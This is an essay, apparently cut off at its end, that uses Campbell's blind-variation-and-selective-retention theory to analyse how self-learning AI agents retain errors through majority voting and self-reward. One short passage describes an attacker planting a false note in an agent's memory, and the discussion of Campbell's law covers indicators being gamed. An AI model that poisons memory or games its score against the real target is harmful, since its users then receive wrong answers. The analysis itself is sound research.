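# Blind variation and selective retention as a model of agents that learn at test time

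## Campbell's theory and the agents that learn while in use

Blind variation and selective retention (BVSR) is a theory of how knowledge grows. The American psychologist Donald T. Campbell (1916–1996) set it out in a 1960 article and broadened it in a 1974 essay, "Evolutionary Epistemology", whose title gave a field its name. The theory holds that every real gain in knowledge starts with guesses that nobody could have known in advance to be right. Testing eliminates most of these guesses, and the rest are retained. Natural selection works this way, and Campbell argued that trial-and-error learning, creative thought and science do too.

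Many AI agents now learn while people are using them, by repeating a similar process. A language model attempts a task several times, a score ranks the attempts, and the best one is used to update the model's weights or is saved in a written memory or a library of tools, which changes what the agent does next. Such a system is called a test-time learning agent because engineers call the period when a trained model is in use "test time". The agent can improve without human help if the score is good, but it may save its own mistakes and build on them if the score is systematically wrong. Campbell's theory has been debated for more than sixty years, so it seems reasonable to use it to predict when agents will build on their mistakes.

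### The three requirements

Campbell restated the core of the 1960 article in his last paper, *From Evolutionary Epistemology Via Selection Theory to a Sociology of Scientific Validity* (1997), published a year after his death. In his account, knowledge grows where three conditions hold. Something must introduce variation, so that attempts differ. A consistent selection process must choose among the attempts, because a criterion that changed every round would sort nothing. And something must preserve and reproduce the winners. Preservation alone is not enough, because a record that nobody reads again would keep a winner without making it any more common.

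Campbell called the variation blind because a real advance has to go beyond the limits of foresight. A wise anticipation based on knowledge somebody already had would not be an advance. In that sense, the successful explorations were "as blind as those which failed". Stein and Lipton (1989), in *Where Guesses Come From*, give the biological version, in which the likelihood of a mutation does not depend on the good or harm it would do. Variation can therefore be blind without being random or making every outcome equally likely. For example, a die loaded towards six is still blind if the loading has nothing to do with which number wins. Whether human conjectures are blind even in this sense is disputed, and Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, suspected that the dispute had lasted half a century partly because neither side had defined its terms.

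Campbell used what he called the Basic Selectionist Dogma to answer the objection that people and animals look first instead of trying everything. He argued that earlier rounds of blind variation and selection produced shortcuts such as eyesight. In his account, each shortcut also runs its own process of variation and selection, using an internal criterion (a "vicarious selector") in place of a direct trial against the world.

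In his 1974 essay, Campbell proposes to extend the natural-selection model to "learning, thought, and science" (quoted in Wuketits 1986, *Evolution as a Cognition Process*). In *Variations in Variation and Selection*, Bickhard and Campbell separate the model entirely from biology and argue that it is the best form of explanation for any case where one thing has come to fit another.

### Popper's conjectures and refutations

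Campbell's theory is closest to Karl Popper's philosophy of science. On Popper's account, scientists put forward bold conjectures and then try to refute them, and the theories worth keeping are those that survive. Nanay (2011), in *Popper's Darwinian Analogy*, traces the comparison with evolution through Popper's whole career. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper already describes scientists as choosing the theory which "by natural selection, proves itself the fittest to survive", and he told Campbell in a 1964 letter that the idea went back at least to the early 1930s.

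Campbell's second condition requires only that the test be consistent, whereas Popper wanted a test that the conjecture could fail. Popper argues in *Science as Falsification* that a scientific theory must be capable of conflicting with some conceivable observation. One contrary observation can contradict a law, but no number of agreeing observations can establish it. This matters for AI agents because they commonly select an answer by majority vote over the model's own answers. A vote counts agreements and includes nothing that could contradict the winning answer, so an agent can meet all three of Campbell's conditions without ever running a test that Popper would have accepted.

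Popper also changed his position on how random the guesses are. He first took conjectures to be as random as mutations. By 1965, probably under the influence of the philosopher Imre Lakatos, he held that trials are not completely random, since an organism is "constantly learning from its mistakes" and stops making some of them. Nanay rightly treats this as a problem for the analogy with Darwin, but it is normal for a learning agent. What the agent has kept from earlier attempts shapes what it tries next, and without that link from the store back to the guesses, errors could not build on each other.

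### Two projects under one name

"Evolutionary epistemology" covers two research projects, and people often mistake arguments about one for arguments about the other. The first, the evolution of epistemological mechanisms (EEM), explains how evolution produced cognitive organs. Wuketits's standard example is the eye, whose retina is most sensitive to the wavelengths at which sunlight is strongest and passes through the atmosphere. The second, the evolutionary epistemology of theories (EET), explains how ideas and theories change through selection among the ideas themselves.

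The projects "do not stand or fall together", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology*. The brain could be a product of natural selection even if science grows in a quite different way, and the reverse could also be true. An agent that revises its answers over an afternoon is a case for EET, because its guesses compete and some of them survive, and this process doesn't depend on how brains evolved.

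Campbell came to think that even EET borrowed too much from biology. The 1997 paper argues for a "general selection theory" in which biological evolution is one of several families of examples. Another is the immune system, which makes many different molecules and mass-produces the few that happen to disable a toxin. On this view, the theory can take ideas from biology without copying every detail, so we can ask whether it applies to an agent without first finding the agent's equivalent of genes.

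### One question, eight samples

Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 6 or by 15. There are 166 multiples of 6 and 66 multiples of 15. Adding them counts the 33 multiples of 30 twice, because those are divisible by both, so the answer is 166 + 66 − 33 = 199. An easy mistake is to multiply 6 by 15 and subtract the 11 multiples of 90 instead, which gives 221.

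The variation comes from the language model picking its words partly at random, so it can work through the question eight times and arrive at different answers. Suppose five runs end in 221, two in 199, and one in 232 because it skipped the subtraction. The agent has no answer key, so it selects an answer by vote, and 221 wins with five of the eight.

Retention can take several forms. The agent might adjust the model's weights to make the reasoning behind 221 more likely, so that next time perhaps six runs in eight reach that answer. It might write itself a note, "to count multiples of a or b, subtract the multiples of a × b", and read it before the next similar problem. Or it might save a small program that applies the same rule.

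The loop worked as designed, and the same steps would have stored the right method if five of the runs had ended in 199. The saved rule is also correct whenever the two numbers have no common factor, so the agent could use it successfully for weeks. For 4 and 9, for example, it correctly gives 334.

The same three parts appear in most of the systems that people now build this way, though what fills them varies a good deal.

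| Type of agent | What it samples | What scores the samples | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | n answers to one question | A second model's rating, a vote or a test | Nothing |
| Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) | Many answers to each unlabelled question | Agreement with the model's own majority answer | Changed weights |
| Memory agents | Attempts at a task | The model's own verdict, or a signal from the task | Written notes and records of past attempts |
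| Skill libraries | Short programs or procedures | Whether the program runs and the task looks finished | Programs to call again later |
| Program search | Variants of a program | An evaluator that runs each variant and returns a number | A pool of high scorers, which the model varies in the next round |

Unlike the other agents in the table, best-of-n has variation and selection but does not learn, because the model is unchanged after the user receives the winning answer. A bad choice therefore gives one user a wrong answer but does not affect later ones. In *Universal Selection Theory*, a chapter defending Campbell, Cziko distinguishes a single step of selection from cumulative selection, in which the best variants become the starting point for new ones. Program search is cumulative in this sense. The other agents achieve a similar result less directly, since changed weights, an old note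 or a saved tool all alter what the agent will try next.

An agent can also learn without generating guesses and selecting among them, as when a user tells it the office's opening hours and it writes them down. Cziko calls such processes instructionist and compares them to copying a program from one computer to another on a diskette. The second computer can then do more, although nobody has discovered anything. Copying can spread a mistake, but the mistake has to originate elsewhere.

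### Criterion-shaped error

The criterion is what the agent uses to choose, such as the vote in the example. The target is what the criterion is meant to measure, here the correct count. A criterion-shaped error is a mistake that the agent keeps because it does well on the criterion, even though it misses the target. Falsehoods that accumulate in the store for other reasons are not criterion-shaped errors.

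Random error is the most familiar of these. The single 232 in the example is an error that the vote did not favour, and drawing more samples reduces its effect. More samples do not help against 221 if that is the model's most common answer, because a vote over 800 runs will select it more reliably than a vote over eight.

Forgetting is a failure of retention. An agent may lose the right method, perhaps because training on later questions overwrote it or because the memory filled up and the oldest notes were deleted. The loss can be serious, but it can happen even if no wrong answer scored well.

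Damage can also come from an attacker, who might slip a false note into the agent's memory. The agent never sampled or scored that note. This boundary is less firm than the other two, since an attacker may write something designed to score well and leave the agent to select and keep it. The attacker has then supplied the guess, but the flaw in the criterion is one the agent could have found through its own guesses.

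Two checks help with a doubtful case. The first keeps the samples and the store as they were but replaces the criterion with a scorer that matches the target. An error shaped by the criterion would never have entered the store under that scorer, whereas a planted note would still be there. The second runs the loop again on fresh samples under the original criterion. A slip that won one vote by luck will probably lose the next, while an error shaped by the criterion tends to come back.

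Campbell recognized the human version of the problem. The 1997 paper argues that even where the world helps select beliefs, other forces also select them, and some of those forces make the beliefs less accurate. Campbell called these other forces co-selectors. A scientific community, for example, must hold together as a group to carry any knowledge, and what keeps it together can bias its beliefs about the world.

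### Forecast or description

Critics have long suspected that selection theories are true by definition. Cziko illustrates the charge with Campbell's own statement that gaining knowledge "of necessity" involves fumbling in the dark. No observation could contradict the claim in that form. Cziko replies that the general claim can also be stated in a form that could be false. Knowledge could conceivably come from prayer, or from passively absorbing associations, as many English-speaking philosophers believed it did, and then Campbell would be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry also treats the success of selection models as an empirical question, which can't be settled until someone builds adequate models.

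This reply answers a philosopher's worry, but someone running an agent wants to know whether this particular loop, left on for a week, will end up with more falsehoods in its store than it started with. Campbell's own evidence on that question is awkward for his theory. He noticed that the model of variation, selection and reproduction fitted the Appalachian churches of his grandfather, uncle and cousins as well as it fitted science. It also fits the Romance languages, even though Portuguese is not adapted to Portugal. Campbell concluded that the analogy with evolution does nothing to justify scientific beliefs.

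From the three requirements alone, we can predict only that whatever the criterion favours will become more common. To predict errors, we also need to know how often the particular agent's model produces each wrong answer, how the criterion scores those answers against the right one, and how much of the selected output is carried into the next round. An engineer can estimate all of these before starting the loop. If Campbell's theory can turn such estimates into a forecast of which errors will spread, and roughly how fast, it is a predictive theory of these agents. It would be much less useful if it could only explain errors after they occurred, by saying that the criterion must have favoured them.

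## Variation: whether a language model's guesses are blind

When a language model gets the question about multiples of 6 or 15 wrong, its answer is usually plausible. It might output 221, but it is very unlikely to output 7. The model has learned about counting problems from its training text, and this narrows its guesses before anything scores them. Critics of Campbell have made the same point about scientists for decades, and many conclude that his theory goes wrong at its first step, blind variation. The dispute is partly about words, but it matters in practice for agents because whatever narrows the guesses also determines which mistakes occur often enough to win a vote.

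### Guidance from earlier trials

Campbell replied, as he had about eyesight, that earlier blind trials had produced the guidance. Stein and Lipton developed this reply in detail, and they admit that if conjectures were really random, it would be a miracle that astronomers think of asteroids rather than steroids. Biology has a similar puzzle, since a single mutation could hardly produce a wing. Biologists answer that a half-wing may have been useful for something else, such as trapping insects, and that later changes built on it. Stein and Lipton call the mental equivalents of a half-wing "epistemic preadaptations". These are heuristics, by which they mean anything that restricts the hypotheses a person comes up with. For example, a chemist who can't explain how a compound behaves might start from explanations that worked for similar compounds.

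One heuristic may come from another, more general one, but the chain has to end somewhere. Stein and Lipton think it ends either in something innate or in a blind guess. They don't think an innate heuristic counts as blind just because biological evolution produced it. If it did, a creature born with all its beliefs would be a blind guesser, and the theory would explain nothing about how anyone thinks.

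This reply is harder to apply to language models. Most of their guidance comes from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word across a huge amount of text. The training algorithm calculates which direction of change in the weights would make the actual next word more probable and moves the weights that way, rather than trying out changes and keeping the good ones. The people who wrote the text may well have learned by trial and error, but counting their trials as the model's own would be the same kind of attribution that Stein and Lipton refuse to make in biology.

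A chemist keeps a heuristic because it helped to explain compounds, whereas pretraining keeps whatever helps to predict text. That can include common mistakes as well as correct methods, since people write down both. The model then uses these habits for other tasks, much as the half-wing served another purpose before it was used for flight.

Heuristics can also prevent discoveries. The philosopher Peter Skagestad objected that they often keep their users from finding new approaches, whereas a biological preadaptation makes further adaptation more likely. Stein and Lipton reply that preadaptations can be limiting too, because animals with the wrong ones die out in situations that others could have adapted to. This seems a fair defence of the analogy, but the limitation still matters to someone running an agent. A model that always subtracts the multiples of a × b can solve many counting problems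 quickly, but it will rarely look for a common factor of a and b.

Another philosopher, Paul Thagard, objected in 1980 that scientists guess with a purpose. Nobody is working to improve genes, he argued, but "theories have people trying to make them better". Stein and Lipton, who quote this line, answer that if a scientist's purpose doesn't change which hypotheses come to mind, the analogy still holds, and if it does, purpose is one more heuristic that restricts the guesses. But "heuristic" then covers every possible influence on a guess, so no evidence about purposeful thinking could count against the theory. We can leave purpose aside for a language model, because the wording of the prompt changes the probability of every answer, and those are the probabilities we need for a forecast.

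### When the same knowledge produces and judges a guess

Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited*, argues that people have used "blind" in three senses. Guesses are random if they are all equally likely, and unjustified if nobody knows in advance that they are good. A guess is undirected if the factors that determine whether it succeeds had no influence on whether it occurred. Biologists mean "undirected" when they call mutation blind, and a loaded die can be blind in this sense even though its outcomes are not equally likely.

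Campbell later tried "unjustified" as a replacement for "blind". Kronfeldner accepts that new hypotheses are unjustified, but thinks this means little more than that ideas can fail, which makes the theory nearly true by definition. Kronfeldner thinks the stronger claim, that hypotheses are undirected, is false. The main example is August Kekulé, the chemist who proposed that the benzene molecule is a ring. Kekulé's knowledge of chemistry helped produce the idea, and he then used the same knowledge to judge it. Kronfeldner calls this overlap "coupling".

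Kronfeldner also uses coupling to answer Stein and Lipton. A half-wing limits which later changes are possible, but it doesn't make useful mutations more frequent. Knowledge does make useful ideas more frequent, because people use it both to come up with ideas and to judge them. A chemist's standards came out of earlier selection among chemical ideas, whereas selection among giraffes did not produce the trees they feed from.

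Heintz (2018), in *Updating Evolutionary Epistemology*, extends the point from one scientist to a community. Discovering an idea and learning it from someone else rely partly on the same mental abilities and background knowledge, so the processes that produce an idea also affect how well it spreads. Newton invented calculus to solve problems in mechanics, and its usefulness in mechanics helped it succeed. Heintz concludes that variation in science is not blind, and that Campbell's scheme leads researchers to overlook the connection between how ideas arise and how people receive them.

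Kronfeldner and Heintz seem right about coupling, but in their examples the shared knowledge was mostly correct. An agent that selects by vote can have the coupling without the knowledge. An answer's chance of winning depends only on how often the model produces it and its rivals, so production and selection are very tightly coupled. This directs the guesses strongly towards the selection criterion, but not towards the correct answer. The same misunderstanding leads five runs to 221, and their agreement makes 221 the winner. If the agent instead runs a program that counts the multiples one by one, the model's habits have almost no influence on the verdict, unless the model built the same bad rule into the program.

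Another of Stein and Lipton's defences is that guesses may look guided only because the bad ones are hidden. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a swindler tells half of a mailing list of gamblers that team A will win and the other half that it will lose, drops the half that got the wrong prediction, and repeats. After a few rounds, the remaining gamblers have seen only correct predictions. A scientist may likewise forget, or never notice, all the ideas that failed.

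Kronfeldner replies that there is little evidence for such hidden, discarded guesses in people's minds, and cites experiments by Seifert and colleagues (1995) on sudden insight. Taking a longer break from a problem did not by itself make insight more likely, but coming across a chance clue after getting stuck did. An engineer can record every sample from a language model and count how often each answer appears, so we can measure its discarded guesses instead of inferring them.

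### Whether selection has anything left to explain

The psychologist Liane Gabora thinks a selection theory is unnecessary if guesses are guided. Natural selection explains how a population improves even though its new variants are no better than chance. Gabora (2011), in *An Analysis of the 'Blind Variation and Selective Retention' Theory of Creativity*, argues that if the variants already tend towards good ideas, this bias explains the improvement instead of selection. She says creative people succeed by "generating few possibilities intelligently", so they don't need to produce many and discard most of them. Gabora (2010), in *Why Blind-Variation Selective-Retention is an Inappropriate Explanatory Framework for Creativity*, had already objected that it is unclear what Campbell's theory adds to ordinary two-stage theories, in which people generate ideas and then explore them.

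The objection is right that bias can explain much of an agent's success, but selection can contribute too. As Kronfeldner points out, a process can still be Darwinian in a wide sense if the variation is partly directed, because selection is unnecessary only when every guess is right. We can estimate how much each contributes. Suppose the answer to the counting question could be any whole number from 1 to 1,000. A program that picked at random would be right 0.1 per cent of the time. The model in the earlier example gave the correct answer, 199, in two runs out of eight, so if that is its usual rate, its training accounts for the rise to 25 per cent. Using a perfect checker to choose among eight samples would raise the success rate to about 90 per cent, so selection would add 65 percentage points. A vote over the same eight samples would usually choose 221, so the agent would do worse than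 if it had taken a single sample.

Gabora also argues that people have ideas one after another, and that each idea changes the standard by which they judge the next, so there is no fixed criterion and no real selection among competing ideas. The argument applies to an agent that keeps revising a draft and changes its view of the task as it goes, but not to eight separately sampled answers to the same question, because the same vote chooses among them all.

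Gabora and Steel (2021) go further in *An evolutionary process without variation and selection*, which presents a mathematical model of a group of identical entities. These could be early forms of life or human minds. When one entity encounters something new in its environment, a chain of reactions inside it creates a product that benefits it. The others come across the product and benefit too, so the whole group improves without competition between variants. A team of agents could do something similar if one wrote a useful tip in a shared file and the rest read it. But Gabora and Steel assume that the product is beneficial. An agent has to find out whether a tip is any good, and it is hard to see how it could do this without some kind of selection.

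### Simonton's measure of sightedness

Simonton answers the critics by treating blindness as a matter of degree. Each idea gets three numbers between 0 and 1. The first, p, is the probability that the person comes up with the idea. The second, u, is how useful it turns out to be, which for a question with one right answer is either 1 or 0. The third, v, is how much the person knew about its usefulness beforehand, from complete ignorance at 0 to full knowledge at 1. The sightedness of a single idea is p × u × v. For a set of k ideas, sightedness is the average:

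S = (1/k) × Σ pᵢuᵢvᵢ

Blindness is whatever remains, so B = 1 − S.

The table below applies this to two imaginary models answering the counting question. Both give the right answer, 199, on 40 per cent of tries. When Model A is wrong, it usually makes the same mistake, while Model B's errors are split evenly between two wrong answers. The value of v is 0.5 throughout, which stands for an educated guess.

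| Answer | u | v | p in Model A | p × u × v in A | p in Model B | p × u × v in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 199 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 221 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 232 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Average (S) | | | | 0.067 | | 0.067 |

Both models have a sightedness of about 0.067 and a blindness of about 0.933. The blindness is high partly because of the formula. The probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so S can't exceed 1/k for a list of k answers. With three answers, even a model that always gave 199, with full prior knowledge that it was right, would score only 0.33. Adding wrong answers that the model never gives would lower the score further. It therefore makes more sense to compare models on the sightedness of a single answer, which here is 0.20.

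The hardest number to get is v, because Simonton's numbers describe what goes on in one person's head and a language model has no obvious equivalent. As a rough substitute, an engineer could ask the model how confident it is before anyone checks the answer, and see how well this confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. But leaving v out would make it hard to tell knowledge from luck. Simonton gives the example of someone who always calls heads and happens to be betting on a coin loaded towards heads. This person is usually right but knows nothing about the coin. Similarly, the model's rule for counting multiples works for 4 and 9 because they have no common factor, so a high score on such questions would not show that the model knows when the rule fails.

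*The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (Simonton, 2022) changed the definition so that blindness depends on v alone. Under this definition, all the answers in the table are half blind, however probable they are. Simonton also uses the term "problem finding" for cases where a favourite guess turns out to be useless, because a firm expectation has failed and the surprise usually makes the person keep looking. An agent that selects by vote doesn't get this benefit, because its favourite wins and it never discovers that there was a problem.

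Kronfeldner objects that blindness in the biologist's sense has no degrees. Variation can be more or less directed, but "undirected" means no direction at all. Simonton replies that literal blindness comes in degrees, since someone with 20/200 vision is legally blind and someone with 20/250 vision is blinder. Both accept that guidance comes in degrees, so their disagreement over the word matters little for a forecast. A bigger problem is that Simonton's measure gives Models A and B the same score even though one of them will build up errors and the other won't.

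### Clustered and scattered errors

Suppose each model answers the question 1,000 times and the agent takes the most common answer. Model A should answer 221 about 550 times and 199, the correct answer, about 400 times. Model B should answer 199 about 400 times and each wrong answer about 300 times. The most common answer is almost certain to be wrong for Model A and right for Model B, although single samples from the two models are equally likely to be correct.

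A model can be wrong most of the time and still do well in a vote. If it gives the right answer on 10 per cent of tries and spreads the other 90 per cent evenly over thirty wrong answers, each wrong answer gets only 3 per cent and the right one wins easily. But a model that is right 45 per cent of the time will lose if all its errors are the same, because that one wrong answer gets 55 per cent. The result depends on how often the right answer appears compared with the most common wrong one, which the overall error rate doesn't measure.

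A model's wrong answers scatter when they have many separate causes. The model might drop a digit in one run and miscount in another, and these slips rarely lead to the same number. A shared cause, such as a rule that the model picked up in pretraining and applies in most runs, makes the wrong answers cluster. They also cluster when a question has few possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, all errors land on the same answer whatever caused them, because only one answer is wrong. If a model is equally accurate on questions with few and with many possible answers, we should therefore expect votes to go wrong more often on those with few.

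Separate samples from a language model are independent only in the statistical sense that the result of one run has no effect on the next. They also meet part of Campbell's original description of blindness, which Simonton quotes from the 1960 article, because a correct trial is no more likely to come late in the series than early. But the samples all share the model's misconceptions, just as all throws of a loaded die share its bias. The theorems that promise good results from majority votes need voters who are each more likely to be right than wrong, and repeated sampling doesn't ensure that they are.

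Adding randomness is only a partial solution. Engineers can raise a model's "temperature", which makes improbable words more likely at each step. This spreads the guesses out but doesn't change which next word is most probable. A strong misconception may therefore survive, and the extra randomness will also cause some errors in runs that would have been correct.

### How often a right answer appears

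Coverage is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. If each sample is right with probability p, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For the model that gives 199 a quarter of the time, eight samples provide 90 per cent coverage. At p = 0.01, a hundred samples reach 63 per cent and a thousand reach more than 99.9 per cent.

Coverage can rise while the accuracy of voting falls. With Model A, drawing more samples makes it more certain that 199 is among them, and more certain that 221 will win the vote. High coverage shows that an agent with a good enough criterion could have picked the right answer, but not that the actual agent will pick it.

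High coverage can also come from luck. If the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, random guessing has a 63 per cent chance of finding the right one within 1,000 tries. Simonton warns about lucky guesses for a similar reason, since a success that nobody can explain may be a fluke. It is worth reading the reasoning behind a rare correct answer before counting it as something the model can do. Luck is less of a concern in tasks where a guess is unlikely to succeed, such as writing a long program that must pass many tests.

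### New solutions or more frequent ones

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers that earn a reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from an automatic check, such as comparing the model's final answer with a known solution. Researchers disagree about whether this training gives models new solutions or only makes them use their existing ones more often.

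The best-known evidence that reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more frequent comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025). According to the informal review *Some Interesting Papers on RLVR*, the trained models were right on a larger share of tries when given about 1,000 tries at each problem. But the base models, which had not had this training, solved a larger share of the problems at least once.

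A made-up example shows how both can be true. Suppose a base model solves an easy problem on 30 per cent of tries and a hard one on 1 per cent. It averages 15.5 per cent, and in 1,000 tries at each it will almost certainly solve both. Suppose training then reduces the variation in the model's guesses, which raises its success rate on the easy problem to 90 per cent but cuts it to 0.01 per cent on the hard one. The average rises to about 45 per cent, but the chance of solving the hard problem in 1,000 tries drops to about 10 per cent.

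*Some Interesting Papers on RLVR* lists other findings that support the same conclusion. *The Invisible Leash* reports that RLVR mostly shifts probability among solutions the model already had. Another paper finds that RLVR leaves about 80 per cent of a model's weights unchanged, compared with about 20 per cent for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The evidence from weights is less direct, because a small change to the weights could still produce new behaviour. The review also notes that learning from a stronger model's answers does seem to add ability. We would expect this if RLVR is limited by what the model can find by sampling from itself.

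The main evidence on the other side is *ProRL* (2025), which claims in its full title that prolonged reinforcement learning "expands reasoning boundaries". One reader commenting on the review calls it a strong counterexample and suggests that other papers may have missed the effect because their training was too short, or because it let the model's answers become so similar that the model stopped exploring. The reader also mentions AlphaZero, a game-playing system that began with no knowledge of how to play well and became better than any human through reinforcement learning alone. The review's author replies that language models may work differently, since a board game doesn't require a player to learn complicated concepts about the world first, but admits that this doesn't explain successes in more complex games.

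The two sides are probably closer than they sound. A language model gives some probability, however tiny, to every possible string of words, so no solution is strictly new. "New" has to mean something like "too rare to appear in a given number of samples". Even a base model that fails 1,000 times in a row could have a success rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Training can also bring rare solutions within reach in stages. If a problem needs two skills that each work on 1 per cent of tries, independently of each other, the model solves it once in 10,000 tries. Practice on easier problems might raise each skill's success rate to 90 per cent, and so the combined rate to 81 per cent. Someone who had tested the base model with 1,000 samples would probably call the solution new, but someone who had tested it with 100,000 would almost certainly have seen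 it already.

This kind of progress depends on having some successes to reward. If a solution appears once in a million samples, the agent will need about a million samples on average to get its first reward, far more than most agents can draw for one question. How much an agent can learn from its own attempts therefore depends heavily on its coverage at the number of samples it can draw.

Gabora's objection applies well to one of the experiments in *Some Interesting Papers on RLVR*. *Spurious Rewards* trained Qwen, a family of language models, with random rewards, and its mathematics scores still went up. The rewards contained no information about which answers were correct, so selection can't have caused the improvement. Training must have strengthened tendencies the model already had. The effect did not extend to other models, so it doesn't show that rewards are generally irrelevant, but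 it does make a rising score weak evidence that an agent's criterion is good. Running the same loop with random rewards would show how much of the gain comes from the criterion.

The loss of variation is also riskier for an agent that learns while in use. When the reward comes from a known solution, the answers that become more common are usually correct. If the agent instead rewards agreement with its own most common answer, and that answer is 221, other answers, including 199, will become rare.

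## The criterion: what a stand-in for the truth selects

An agent that votes on how many numbers are divisible by 6 or 15 uses agreement among its own answers as a substitute for counting the numbers. Campbell called such substitutes vicarious selectors and thought that almost all knowledge depends on them. His account of why they work also suggests when they will fail, and later research on perception and scientific publishing makes this suggestion more precise.

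### Sight instead of collision, thought instead of action

An animal that can't see finds out about a wall by bumping into it. One that can see can rule out that path from a distance, and one that can think may rule out several paths without moving. In *Without Miracles*, Cziko describes how the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler tested this by placing a desired object behind bars or a window, so that the animal had to move away from the object before it could reach it. Chickens ran about until they happened on a spot from which they could see the way round. Chimpanzees managed the task intelligently, and on problems like this they often paused and then carried out the whole solution in one go, which Köhler called insight. Cziko suggests that during the pause the brain tries out different ways of seeing the problem until it recognises one that leads to a solution.

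Campbell arranged these substitutes in a nested hierarchy, in which each selector partly replaces a slower and more dangerous one. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Vicarious Selectors* explains that a selector of this kind acts in anticipation of something else, usually the environment. Its example is a growing crystal, which holds molecules in an arrangement that would have been stable even without the crystal. A perfect vicarious selector would likewise choose, but sooner, what the slower test would have chosen.

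Bickhard and Campbell explain why living things need such substitutes. An animal has to adjust its behaviour according to how well it is surviving, but it can't use survival itself as the signal, because a dead animal can't learn. It needs something that stands in for survival, such as pain or hunger. They also argue that if a process regularly fits some requirement, past or present selection must have produced the fit, since luck could explain a single success but hardly a regular one. A selector that is usually right must therefore have become so through earlier corrections.

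A stand-in for the truth that was selected under past conditions can fail when conditions change. Campbell wrote in *Evolution and Cognition* that eyes are adaptive "in the normal ecology within which they evolved", and that natural selection always fits an organism to a past environment. He gives the example of a New England fruit tree. Over many generations, late frosts and missed warm springs have adjusted the tree's rules for responding to temperature and daylight. The rules suit most years, but in an unusual year the tree can still lose its whole crop to a late frost.

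Some substitutes have also been corrected more than others. Campbell pointed out that one could reasonably say natural selection would not have given us untrustworthy eyes, but nobody would say the same of fellow scientists. Scientists can often trust each other, which he attributed to fragile social systems that developed through culture.

*The Organization of Knowledge* (2022) objects that Campbell never explained what it is for one thing to stand in for another. It proposes that a stand-in regulates the organism's behaviour and internal state, which a theory concerned only with selection cannot describe. The objection seems fair for animals. It is less of a problem for an AI agent, because its engineers decide what the score is supposed to measure, although the score may not measure what they intended.

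### Campbell's law

Campbell also worked on how governments can tell whether their social programmes are effective. *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976) states what people now call Campbell's law: the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator distorts the process it is supposed to monitor.

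He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. Some American police departments were judged by their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes they solved, so a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, probably including some committed by others. In Texarkana, private contractors paid according to pupils' test scores taught the answers to questions on the final test. Soviet nail factories with targets for total weight made the largest nails, and those with targets for number made the smallest.

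Campbell comes closest to testing his law when he compares Chicago's voting statistics with its census. Elections had elaborate safeguards against fraud and the census had few, yet people trusted the census more. Campbell thought they were right to, because votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, whereas politicians had hardly used the census for anything until recently.

Campbell doesn't seem to have connected the law to his theory of vicarious selectors, even though he was working on both at the same time. He presented a version of the 1976 paper at a conference in Hungary in May 1974, the year "Evolutionary Epistemology" appeared. But the 1976 paper cites neither that essay nor the 1960 article, and his last paper on selection theory doesn't mention the law. He comes closest to making the connection in that last paper, when he discusses the co-selectors that make scientific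 beliefs less accurate. He also mentions a graduate student who falsified data and had a successful career as a result.

Campbell's discussion of school tests shows how his theory of vicarious selectors and his law fit together. He thought achievement tests could be good indicators of what pupils know "under conditions of normal teaching aimed at general competence". Those are the conditions in which people had found the tests useful. Once teachers aim at the test, its takers include pupils unlike any it was designed for, such as those who have memorised the answers and little else. The theory implies that a stand-in may fail in unfamiliar cases, and the law adds that relying on the stand-in tends to produce such cases.

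### Hypothetical realism

If every test is a substitute for some other test, it is hard to see how anyone could know that the tests lead to the truth. Campbell agreed that nobody could, and said he had always sided with the sceptics on this question. His position, which he called hypothetical realism, assumes without proof that a world exists independently of our beliefs and that science sometimes describes it correctly. We can then ask how selection could have produced those correct descriptions. *Epistemological Prospects of Evolutionary Models of the Growth of Knowledge* (Vecchi, 2014) traces the same approach to a question Campbell asked in 1977: which ways of acquiring knowledge would be most reliable for creatures like us in a world like the one we believe we live in?

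This could be circular. Vecchi opens with a warning from the philosopher Philip Kitcher that bad methods may lead us to false beliefs, which we then use to argue that the methods are good. Campbell could not rule this out, but he offered a way to compare beliefs. In his view, selection justifies a belief to the extent that the state of the world plausibly helped select it. For example, an echo on a radar screen is some evidence of an aeroplane, and an echo with a detailed pattern is better evidence. But the pattern is weaker evidence if the radar itself could have produced it.

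Campbell made a similar comparison between two kinds of oracle. Some caribou hunters roasted a shoulder blade and used the cracks in the bone to choose which way to hunt, following a procedure that kept anyone's hunches from affecting the result. In ancient Egypt, some statues of gods contained hidden tubes through which priests could speak. Campbell thought a laboratory experiment was like the shoulder blade, because the scientist may hope for a particular answer but can't control which one comes. A model that votes on its own answers is closer to the priest, because it produces the verdict itself, but it also receives that verdict.

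According to hypothetical realism, selection can lead to truth when the facts have some influence on what survives, but this is not guaranteed. The position doesn't specify how often the facts have such influence, and some researchers think they hardly ever do.

### Whether fitness beats truth

Campbell himself noted, following the sociologist Georg Simmel, that "true" and "useful" become mixed up in any evolutionary account of knowledge. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman thinks the two come apart almost completely. In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021), Prakash, Hoffman and colleagues prove a theorem about animals that must choose between territories and can perceive only a limited number of signals, say n different colours. An animal using the truth strategy works out which state of the world most probably caused the colour it sees, and goes by the payoff of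 that state. An animal using the fitness strategy goes by the average payoff that comes with each colour. If the payoffs and the probabilities of the different states are chosen at random, the chance that the fitness strategy drives the truth strategy to extinction is at least

(n − 3) / (n − 1)

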